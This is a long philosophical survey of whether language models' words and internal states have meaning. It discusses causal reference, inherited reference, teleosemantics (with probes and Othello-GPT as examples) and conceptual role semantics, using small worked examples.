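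On this argument, the word "coconut" in the octopus's messages might also refer to coconuts, even though the octopus couldn't recognise one, because the signals it copied had a history on the islands. But that would not help A fight off a bear. Reference requires much less than understanding, and the externalist argues only that models might have reference. The man in the Chinese Room could likewise hand out characters that refer to hamburgers and still understand no Chinese.

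### Whether joining a chain takes an intention

Kripke held that someone who picks up a name joins the chain only if they intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Ostertag infers that intentions are a necessary part of what makes a name refer, so the name's history alone isn't enough to make a model part of the chain.

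Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the objection. They think any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't tell you they had it, and that it would amount to a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

Others argue that a language model's words can have meaning without the model intending anything by them. Steffen Koch thinks a person's intention matters because it makes her later use of a name continuous with the uses she learned it from, and that a language model's design provides this continuity instead. Developers build models to apply words as the training texts apply them, so a model's names and words for natural kinds keep their reference without any mental state to preserve it. Jessica Pepp rejects the requirement of intention altogether. Millière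 and Buckner report that she appeals to cases of involuntary reference and to the competence of young children, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Emma Borg claims more modestly that a model's sentences have the standing meaning that English gives to sentences of that type, even though the model lacks original intentionality.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training. A model uses texts as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, and such a count doesn't depend on what the philosophers were referring to. The essay still allows that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, but attributes this to the intentions of its designers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, yet it displays a truth because people designed it to. The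 essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own answers as evidence of how ChatGPT works, and these are a poor source for technical details. Its general description of training is correct, but it doesn't clearly refute Koch. Training can preserve the pattern of a name's use without a separate record of its reference, and the two sides disagree about whether preserving the pattern is enough for reference.

Kripke's example of an aardvark named Napoleon doesn't settle the matter either. The owner intends to start a new use of the name, and that competing intention may be what breaks the chain of reference. Someone who repeats "Napoleon" with no particular intention might not break it.

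In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, that language models can't have those intentions, and that their output is therefore meaningless. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means a cricket bat. On their interpretation, the sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most of us would judge that Sita said something false, and that only her intention can explain why.

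Many sentences leave this kind of gap. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even an unambiguous word needs intentions, because the same sounds could belong to any number of possible languages, and a speaker must somehow latch on to the conventions of one. She need not think about this, because the intentions are implicit and consist in the way her concepts explain what she says.

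Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case against such intentions in language models on how the models process text. A tokeniser breaks text into frequent strings of characters, which often don't match meaningful words or parts of words. The string "bat" receives the same vector whether it stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The same kind of network could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, so they doubt it can register that its vectors represent language. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on memories of trains and stations. They argue that a model has stored only which tokens tend to occur together.

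The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because only the starting vector is the same for both meanings. By the last layer, the vector at "bat" in a sentence about caves can be quite different from the one in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that two different vectors don't differ in what they are about unless something gives them an interpretation. That is true, but patterns of firing in Sita's brain also need something to tie them to bats. If training can tie vectors to things in the world, as some philosophers argue, the argument is much less convincing. If nothing can tie them, a model has no implicit intentions to settle what "bat" means, although it might still inherit whatever standing meaning Borg has in mind.

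### Which cause a word refers to

Ostertag's second objection would remain even if intentions were unnecessary. The history of a word contains many causes, and a theory of reference has to explain why the word refers to one of them and not the others. Such an explanation must cite a difference between them. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain this by saying that only John had untreated syphilis, even though just one in ten people with untreated syphilis get paresis.

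The history of the word "water" can explain in the same way why it refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since XYZ played no part in that history. But the history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Every sample of water anyone ever pointed to contained oxygen, so both substances have the same place in the word's history.

Ostertag looks for a more specific difference. Perhaps other speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only in the presence of pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. If we count only what chemists say in scientific exchanges, we need to explain how other speakers defer to exactly those uses, without bringing in the beliefs and intentions that the theory was meant to avoid. Even in the laboratory, the use of "water" varies with the purpose. The exact mixture of isotopes matters to a chemist running an isotopically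 sensitive study, but not to one who just wants a warm bath for a reaction.

This objection is a serious problem for anyone who thinks history alone explains reference, but less of a problem for the claim that models inherit reference. The beliefs, interests and intentions of human speakers could have made "water" refer to H₂O long before anyone trained a model, and the model would then only have to pass the word on. The objection matters more if a machine's states are supposed to refer to things directly, without human speakers to narrow down what those states refer to.

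Cappelen and Dever offer a way to choose among causes that doesn't require the machine to intend anything. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that uses Lucie's finances and social media to give her a credit score of 550, which classes her as a high risk. If its output referred to whoever fits the information in her file, errors in that information could make the output about nobody, or about somebody else, rather than Lucie.

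Cappelen and Dever turn instead to Gareth Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the older villagers mistake a stranger for him. At first their name still refers to the man who left. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the source of most of the important information they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him. Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine can likewise denote an object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. SmartCredit can refer to Lucie because the information in her file came from her, even if all of it is false.

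Dominance depends on more than quantity. Suppose a program that assesses the American economy gradually comes to rely on data from California. When it reports that the outlook is good, the report could be about the whole country's economy or only California's. Cappelen and Dever choose the interpretation that would give us, the program's users, the most knowledge. That choice may depend on whether we care more about precision or generality.

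Hattiangadi and Schoubye are unconvinced by causal theories of what a model's words refer to. A model has the same starting vector for the name "Muhammad" whichever of millions of men it stands for. They argue that this vector either has no dominant source or has one that might be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Context could again help to separate the cases. Their deeper objection is that not every effect represents its cause. A tumour may cause a patient to lose weight, but the weight loss isn't about the tumour. Causal theories alone don't explain what would make a machine's states represent their causes rather than merely result from them.

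### Language models as libraries

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) call their view bibliotechnism: a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning because Carson meant something by the words, even though the photocopier intends nothing. A language model's outputs would similarly derive their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, so the model would not need any reference of its own.

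Unlike a photocopier, a model produces sentences that nobody wrote, so Lederman and Mahowald appeal to how it produces them. They argue that training makes a model causally sensitive to whether a string is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language, and that this sensitivity helps to preserve meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even the ant's trail is intelligible in this sense, because a person who finds it can read it as English by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and they think that the outputs of language models have no other kind.

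Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts contain exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours and produce the same sentences. From this they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. They may be right, but the thought experiment doesn't show that the outputs lack derived meaning. An externalist would expect this result, because the case is a version of Twin Earth, where the two women have the same beliefs but their words refer to different liquids. Likewise, the two models could be identical inside while one produced sentences of English and the other produced sentences of English*.

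Lederman and Mahowald themselves identify a harder case, the novel reference problem. Unlike photocopiers, language models seem able to introduce new names, including names for things they have just made. Suppose a model draws a castle out of punctuation marks, calls the left tower "Brindle" and adds that Brindle has two windows. No earlier speaker used "Brindle" for that tower, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training text.

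Their solution is to attribute beliefs and intentions to the model if that gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. The model could then intend "Brindle" to refer to the tower. Millière and Buckner contrast this with Pepp's suggestion that a model, as it processes its inputs and its own earlier output, might exercise a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, one that doesn't require full beliefs and intentions. Both proposals give the machine a mental capacity that the library view was meant to do without. We could resist them by saying that "Brindle" starts to refer only when a reader takes up the name. That would preserve the comparison with libraries, but then the reader would have introduced the name.

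### What borrowed reference implies for richness

If a model's words refer only because people's words do, its vocabulary can't take it beyond what people can express. Every word it uses came from some human speaker, who could already refer to the same thing. The model can combine the words into sentences that nobody has produced before, but as long as it combines them by the rules of a human language, a person could use the same sentence with the same content. In the notation of the last section,

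E(model) ⊆ E(humans),

so the model can't be richer than humanity as a whole. This is an inference from the inheritance view. It doesn't depend on how large the model is or how well it performs.

A model could still refer to more things than any one person can, because no individual has come across all the names in trillions of words of text. This advantage is somewhat limited, though, because on the externalist view a person can refer to something as soon as she picks up its name. The model would have a clearer advantage over animals. If inherited words have content at all, a language model can express that a field was good last year, which no bee can do by dancing. In this respect it would be far richer than any known system of animal signals, although it would not have contributed any of the meaning itself.

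Coining a name doesn't automatically give a machine a meaning that people lack. When a model introduces a name with a description, as with "Alfred", it describes the thing in borrowed words, and a person could use the same description. "Brindle" isn't borrowed, but people can see the tower and name it themselves. To go beyond human meanings, a machine would have to refer to something that people couldn't already pick out or describe.

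Artificial systems might gain meanings that people lack through direct causal links to the world. Suppose a diagnostic program trains on millions of raw scans, without any reports or labels written by pathologists, and one of its internal states comes to respond to a kind of growth that nobody has distinguished. The growth itself could be the dominant source of the information behind that state. If Cappelen and Dever's principle extends from particular objects to kinds, the state might then refer to something for which people have no word. The same could happen with data from a telescope or a chemical sensor. This argument is an inference from the principle, and the externalists in this debate, who are mainly concerned with words from human text, don't seem to have made it themselves. Cappelen and Dever do remark that SmartCredit might track properties "that we cannot express", but they say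 so while describing a drawback of a theory they later set aside, on which its output refers by fitting a description.

Ostertag's problem about oxygen applies fully here. The scanner, the hospital's procedures and the surrounding tissue also help cause the scans, and no chain of human speakers has already settled which of these causes the program's state is about. Cappelen and Dever would settle it by asking which interpretation gives us the most knowledge. That could work for a growth that pathologists can learn to recognise. It seems much less likely to favour a referent that people could never know anything about, so this test may limit the machine's content to things people can know about.

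People could also borrow reference back from the machine. According to Putnam and Tyler Burge, speakers rely on experts to determine what some words refer to. A patient can use "arthritis" without knowing exactly which ailments it covers, because doctors know. Cappelen and Dever suggest that artificial systems could be such experts, and that people who extend their minds with these systems would be able to entertain a wider range of contents. If the program printed a label for the new kind of growth, a pathologist who adopted the label could refer to the growth without being able to recognise it, much as Luke refers to Peano. Any lasting advantage for the machine would then have to come from something other than reference, such as the ability to recognise growths of that kind or to work out what follows from finding one.

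## Content fixed by what training selects

A causal theory still has to explain why some effects represent their causes while others, such as a patient's weight loss, don't. According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track so that the system could act accordingly. If training counts as selection, a diagnostic program or a language model could have content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

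### How selection makes error possible

A frog snaps at a passing fly because the fly sets off a certain state in its nervous system. Sometimes a bee sets off the same state, and the frog snaps at the bee. Millière and Buckner point out that if the state is about whatever reliably causes it, we can't say the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly. Bees are among the causes, so the state would mean "fly or bee", and a bee would make it true. If lead pellets set it off too, it would mean "fly or bee or pellet". On this view the state could never be wrong, so it would be only an effect of these things and wouldn't represent them.

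Teleosemantics separates what a state is for from what causes it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Similarly, frogs inherited the state that flies trigger in them because it helped earlier frogs catch flies. Its function is therefore to detect flies, and when a bee triggers it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly.

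A state can even be wrong most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle wastes a little energy on each false alarm, but one missed fox would kill it. If nine alarms in ten are false, the alarm state can still have the function of detecting foxes, because the correct ones kept earlier rabbits alive.

Learning within a lifetime can also create functions, which is how the theory applies to neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, and patterns of activity that lower the penalty tend to persist. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's vectors can be about anything outside text, regardless of how readers interpret its output. This is the symbol grounding problem for systems that compute with vectors. The journal version (2026) sets two conditions for a solution. A model's internal states must stand in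 suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Language models meet the causal condition indirectly, since people who have dealt with tumours write the texts about tumours, and the dispute is mostly about the selection condition.

### Probes, interventions and a standard of correctness

Researchers can test parts of this account on an actual model, and Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain how. A model that continues "The scans of the lung" should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If it simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, "is" would get the higher probability. Researchers might suspect that a vector in one of the model's layers represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

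We begin by training a probe, a simple classifier, on vectors from sentences whose subjects we have already labelled. A linear probe computes a score,

s = w · h + b,

where h is the model's vector, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. It classifies the subject as plural if s is positive and singular if s is negative. If it also does well on sentences outside its own training set, the vectors carry information about number. For a toy case with only two dimensions, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (2, 1). Then s = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the probe classifies the subject as plural.

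The model might not use this information. To test whether it does, we subtract 2w from h. This gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0, and leaves the part of h at right angles to w unchanged. If the model then stops matching verbs to subjects, it was relying on the information we removed. Millière and Buckner cite a similar experiment from 2022, in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects.

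A probe and an intervention together show that the vector is a link in a causal chain, but not that one value would be correct and another incorrect. On a teleosemantic account, the history of training determines which values are correct. Training favoured parameters that made the vector track the subject's number, because the model's penalty fell when it predicted the verb that the writer had used, so the vector is supposed to track number.

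We can now test whether a particular mistake is a case of misrepresentation. Suppose the model continues "The scan of the lungs" with "are". If the probe gives a score of 2, the vector has the value for a plural subject, although the subject is singular. Subtracting 4w moves the vector to (−0.4, −2.2), with a score of −2, and again leaves the rest of it unchanged. If the model now prints "is", we have evidence that a false internal value caused the wrong verb. If the probe had classified the subject as singular from the start, we would look for a fault later in the processing. We could use the same test to find out whether a diagnostic program that labels healthy tissue "malignant" contains a false state or has just broken down.

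Still, this vector tracks a fact about words. We say "The scissors are on the table" even if there is only one pair, so a model that tracked the number of objects would get the verb wrong.

### Othello-GPT and its model of the board

The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce states about something other than the sequences comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board with 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists the squares in order of play but doesn't record which discs changed colour.

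In 2023 Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network that language models use), only on such transcripts. They gave it no information about the rules or the board, but its internal vectors came to encode the position of the game. Nanda and colleagues then found that particular directions in these vectors encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn.

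Nanda and colleagues also changed a square's value inside the model from "yours" to "mine". The transcript stayed the same, but the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. For example, suppose a line of squares has an empty square, two of the opponent's discs and then another empty square. A player can't trap the two discs by playing at one end, but could if the far square held one of the player's own discs. A model that uses its record of the board should therefore give that move a higher probability when we change that record to show a disc there.

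Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquired the function of tracking the board because tracking it helped the model predict moves. When a vector has the value "mine" for a square that holds an opponent's disc, it misrepresents the board, however well it fits the statistics of the transcripts.

Millière and Buckner count Othello-GPT as having a world model in a minimal sense, since relations among its internal states mirror relations on the board and its success depends on this correspondence. But they also report work from 2024 suggesting that the model learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single consistent procedure for working out the position. These heuristics are many local rules that sometimes conflict, which the model adds together to reach a usually reliable answer. One rule might infer a disc's colour from the last move and a few neighbouring squares, and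 fail in unusual positions.

As of 2026, Millière and Buckner also find no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out sequences of future moves to choose the best one. Other transformers do look ahead. Millière and Buckner cite 2024 evidence that a chess model considers positions several moves away, and 2025 work by Dong and colleagues suggesting that language models anticipate some of their text before producing it.

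The patchiness of Othello-GPT's rules matters more for how much the model represents than for whether it represents anything. A frog can represent a fly without a coherent theory of insects, and a state in the model can represent one square even if crude rules set its value. But if the local rules don't add up to a consistent picture, it is harder to credit the model with contents about the whole game, such as that no disc can ever leave the board.

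### Whether predicting text selects for anything beyond text

Othello has fixed pieces and exact rules, whereas a language model's training text is about almost everything. Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that language models can't understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. If training selects a state because it helps predict words, the state's function seems to concern words. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory similarly concludes that when one algorithm turns words into vectors, the vectors' descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The vector for "tumour" would then be about facts such as the word's tendency to appear near "benign" and "biopsy".

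Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can serve one function by serving another. A language model's immediate task is to predict text, but tracking what the text is about may be the most efficient way to predict it. Suppose there are 100 medical conditions, writers describe each in 1,000 ways, and what they write next depends only on the condition. A model that treated every description separately would need 100,000 predictions. A model that first identified the condition would need 100, plus a way to recognise conditions from descriptions. Training should therefore favour internal states that track the condition. They present this as their more controversial argument, and expect it to hold only in limited domains.

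Grindrod, who sides with Butlin on this point, imagines an artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict its texts well, so success at prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world. But a model trained on our texts could still have such content, because teleosemantics makes content depend on what shaped the training data, and medical conditions shaped our texts but not the ones in Grindrod's language.

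Coelho Mollo and Millière think the stronger argument appeals to later training on human feedback. Developers often ask the people who rank a model's answers to favour the more accurate ones. If someone asks whether antibiotics cure viral infections, the correct answer depends on antibiotics and viruses, however often people write the opposite. States that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the facts. The model can make things up quite often and still contain states whose function is to track facts, just as rabbits can have false alarms.

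But people can reward only answers they judge to be true. When raters share a mistaken belief, training rewards the mistake, and a state that tracks what raters accept does better than one that tracks the facts. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The raters' role is one reason to agree, at least on topics where their beliefs are often wrong. When raters check answers against reliable evidence, tracking what they accept is much closer to tracking the facts.

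A more general complaint is that people supply a model's whole connection with the world, since they write the texts and set the targets. That alone wouldn't make the model's content derived. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, and a sheepdog's perceptual states are about sheep whether or not a shepherd interprets them. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raises the harder case of a simple industrial controller, which engineers also tune to behave successfully. A defender of teleosemantics could accept that such a device has a state about temperature, say, but then a system would need very little to have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière already separate content from understanding, noting that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them.

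Grindrod also finds it odd that training on feedback, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content, when models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having content, since simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might have none. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that every vector in a chatbot is about the world, because feedback gives a function only to the states it changes or helps to preserve.

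### Functions of words

Grindrod thinks asking what gives a model's words content is more promising than asking what gives its internal states content. He draws on Ruth Millikan, who treats words and grammatical forms as devices that people keep reproducing because they are useful to both speaker and hearer. Declarative sentences, for instance, have the function of giving hearers beliefs. A particular use gets its function from this history of reproduction, whatever the speaker is thinking, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

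People used the words in a model's training text to do particular jobs, and Grindrod argues that those jobs help explain why the model reproduces the words where it does. On this view, the model's word "tumour" belongs to the same lineage as the doctor's, unlike the ant's trail in the sand. Grindrod also wants to exclude a very simple model that chooses each word based only on the previous one, arguing that it captures too little of why people used the words. It isn't obvious where to draw this line. Even the simple model prints "York" after "New" because people used those words to name a city.

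On this view, a model's sentences can have content even if its vectors have none. But this content, like borrowed reference, can't make the model's meanings richer than ours.

### Training by success at tasks

A system trained on the results of its actions has a more direct connection with the world than a system trained on text. Cameras and limbs alone don't provide this connection. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives its states any function beyond matching. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps for a robot to carry out, but nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so its states have the same functions as they had before it was connected to the robot.

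Later robotic systems combine perception, language and action in training. RT-2 and OpenVLA start from models trained on text and images, and are then trained to turn camera images and people's requests into movements. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series to these examples. They hold that training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

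How far this is true depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a robot learns to put a cup on a shelf from recordings of people steering it. If training penalises it only for departing from the recorded movements, Butlin's objection applies in a new form, because the task is to predict movements. If the robot tries for itself and is rewarded when the cup ends up on the shelf, its states can acquire functions that concern cups and shelves. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games, are similar, although their environment is only a board.

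Many current systems combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, so it is unclear which part has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. For example, a memory file could have the function of recording a patient's test results even if no state of the language model had that function before someone connected the two.

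### How determinate functions are

The frog's state has more than one plausible function. Where its ancestors lived, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. The state helped those frogs by responding to all three. Karen Neander takes it to represent small, dark, moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system picks out. Millikan takes it to represent food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs the state to indicate. If Neander is right, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented it.

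We can state the problem exactly for a trained network. Let D be the set of training examples, and suppose two properties F and G always occur together in it:

F(x) = G(x) for every x in D.

If F and G coincide on every training example, a state that perfectly tracks F has the same value on each example as a state that perfectly tracks G. The two states lead to the same penalty, so training can't select for one over the other.

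In general, a state's function is only as determinate as the contrasts that made a difference in training. Suppose a program is trained on scans in which a faint stripe, left by one scanner, appears on every scan that shows a malignant growth and on no others. Selection then doesn't determine whether the program's state is supposed to track malignancy or stripes. Tests on altered images might show that the state responds to the stripe, but they wouldn't settle what its function is. If 50 of 10,000 training scans showed a malignant growth without a stripe or a stripe without a malignant growth, a state that tracked stripes would be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, so training would weakly favour tracking malignancy.

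This problem is easier to address in networks than in frogs, because researchers can search the training data for cases that separate the two properties, or add such cases and retrain the network. Buckner offers another remedy, which makes content depend on future learning as well. A state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it indicate better over time. On this view, if a program would learn to ignore the stripe after a few corrections, its state was already about malignancy before them. This helps only if the system keeps learning. Many deployed models keep the same parameters from one conversation to the next, so it is hard to say what their own error correction would do.

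### Swampman and accidental duplicates

Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a challenge for any theory that ties content to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man, which talks and acts as he would. But nothing selected the copy's brain states, so they have no functions and, on a teleosemantic theory, no content. Many people find it hard to accept that the copy isn't thinking about anything when it asks for a glass of water.

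Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the corresponding verdict for machines. They imagine a Swamp LLM, an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. It would answer every question as the trained model does, but its states would represent nothing, because no process would have determined which of its outputs count as successes. Even brief training could begin to give it content. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its parameters result from the original's training.

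In another of their examples, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same parameters as one that was also trained on human feedback. The first model has whatever content prediction alone can provide, but lacks the content that the second gained from feedback.

Whether this result is acceptable depends on what we want from a theory of content. If content is supposed to explain what a system does next, it seems to add nothing, because the duplicates behave identically. If it is supposed to explain why a system has the states it has, and what counts as getting something wrong, history is relevant and the accidental model lacks something. Comparing richness would therefore require knowing how a model was made, because its behaviour and a complete list of its parameters would not be enough to determine which contents it has.

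### Contents no animal was selected to have

If the account above is right, a state that tracks whether a grammatical subject is plural has a content that no frog or bee has. People have that content too, so it doesn't make a machine's meanings richer than ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that unfamiliar training histories and standards of success could also give models partly or wholly alien contents. A model might track features that matter for prediction, reward or control but don't match the categories people use, even if people wrote its training text.

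The source of the reward strongly affects which contents training can produce. A diagnostic program trained on pathologists' labels gains nothing by distinguishing two kinds of growth that pathologists always label alike. If it is trained instead on whether patients were alive five years later, and the two kinds have different outcomes, training can favour a state that tells them apart. No animal evolved to distinguish these growths on a scan, and no pathologist has learned to. The program's state would then have a content that humans do not express, though the example does not show that they cannot. Feedback from human raters is a less likely source of such contents, since raters can directly reward only distinctions that they notice.

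Survival alone doesn't determine what the state represents. The state might represent one kind of growth, a thickening of the surrounding tissue that accompanies the growth, or a poor chance of living five years. If it represents a poor chance of survival, English can already express that, and the program has only found a new way to detect it. To show that the state represents a kind of growth, we would need training cases in which the growth or the thickening occurred without the other, and evidence that those cases shaped the state. Researchers would have to notice both properties before they could look for such cases, and by then they could name the growth.

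## Content fixed by relations among concepts

Causal and selection theories tie each state to the world separately. Conceptual role semantics starts with the relations between states, such as a doctor's inferences from "The tumour is malignant" to "It may spread" and "We should operate". Language models encode many connections among words. If such connections are enough for content, a model could mean something by "malignant" without any link of its own to tumours.

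### The case for meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably have important aspects of meaning already. They first dispute the assumption behind Bender and Koller's octopus, that a word needs a connection to its referent to have meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, although there is no such thing.

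Words for ordinary objects raise a similar difficulty. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People learn the word without having considered all these cases. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we call something a postage stamp, very roughly, if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" then depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

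Another example comes from Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory in the 1980s. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most of us can say little about what mass ultimately is, but our thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and the arguments above don't show that it is irrelevant. The octopus lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has others. On this view, meaning can grow gradually. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery connected the word with "hydrogen" and "oxygen".

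### How a model could learn roles from text

Linguists have long held that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces this distributional hypothesis to Zellig Harris in 1954. We can see how it works by counting how often three words occur near three others in an imaginary collection of texts:

| | near "biopsy" | near "case" | near "concert" |
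|---|---|---|---|
| tumour | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| cyst | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| violin | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of similarity multiplies two rows entry by entry, adds the results and divides by the product of the rows' lengths. For "tumour" and "cyst" this gives (48 + 48) / (10 × 10) = 0.96. For "tumour" and "violin" it gives 18 / (10 × 5) = 0.36, which is above zero only because doctors and violinists both use the word "case".

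Language models learn vectors that they can use for word sequences absent from their training data. They don't work from a table of counts, which Schüle notes could need 10⁵⁰ entries to cover every sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000.

However, words that occur in similar contexts can have different conceptual roles. "Malignant" and "benign" occur in nearly the same contexts, but a doctor draws opposite conclusions from them. To predict what comes after "The tumour is benign, so", a model has to respond to that difference. Its version of a conceptual role would therefore be how its states affect one another and its output, and the distance between two vectors would capture only part of that.

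Piantadosi and Hill think that training on text can produce such roles because people's own conceptual roles shaped the text. They compare this with inferring a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of single proteins. Its training data contain no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The analogy is imperfect, since chemistry determines a protein's shape much more tightly than a writer's concepts determine her next word. Still, it shows that a system trained on one kind of data can learn structure that isn't explicit in the data.

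Millière and Buckner doubt that word statistics amount to conceptual roles in the required sense. A doctor who calls a tumour malignant but denies that it could ever spread has made a mistake, whereas a model that prints the same two sentences may only have produced an improbable sequence. A history of selection might supply a standard of correctness, but then the relations alone would not fix the content. Millière and Buckner add that Block's theory required a conceptual role to connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

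### Hot, cold and Newman's objection

Suppose a system has four words for temperatures, and all we know about them is how far apart they are. Put "hot" at 0, "warm" at 1, "cool" at 2 and "cold" at 3. The distance between the words at positions *i* and *j* is |*i* − *j*|. If we reverse the line, each position *i* becomes 3 − *i*, and

|(3 − i) − (3 − j)| = |i − j|.

Reversing the order of the four words leaves every distance the same. "Hot" is still one step from "warm" and three from "cold", but it now sits where "cold" was. Of the 24 ways to match the four words with the four temperatures, two fit the distances exactly, one in which "hot" means hot and one in which it means cold.

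Logical symbols have the same problem. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false. Suppose T ∗ T gives T and every other combination of T and F gives F. If T means true and F means false, ∗ means "and". But if T means false and F means true, the result is false only when both inputs are false, so ∗ means "or". Adding "not" and a symbol for the other connective doesn't help, because we can swap true with false and "and" with "or" throughout without changing any of the relations. People's symbols don't have this ambiguity, partly because people generally try to assert what is true, which is a fact about how they use the symbols.

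The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure, meaning the pattern of relations among things whose nature we don't know. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure we like, if it has enough members. For example, we could match "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold" with a spoon, the Moon, last Tuesday and the number 7, and define a relation that holds between two of these items exactly when the first item's word names a higher temperature than the second's. The words would then match those four items as well as they match temperatures. So if we say only that a system's states have the same structure as some part of the world, we say little more than that the world contains enough things.

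One reply is that the associations in real vocabularies aren't symmetrical. English speakers associate "hot" with fire, fever and chilli, and "cold" with ice and sneezing. If "hot" has a neighbour with no counterpart near "cold", reversing the words changes the pattern of associations. Adding "fire" one step beyond "hot" and "ice" one step beyond "cold" isn't enough, because we can still reverse the whole sequence.

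This solves the reversal problem but not Newman's. An irregular pattern gives each word a unique place, but the whole pattern could still match a collection of unrelated things. A defender can reply that only natural relations count, such as being hotter than something, and not relations made up by listing pairs. That excludes the spoon and the Moon, but it doesn't by itself exclude reversal, because "colder than" is as natural as "hotter than". The reply also relies on a fact about the world that the system's internal relations don't supply.

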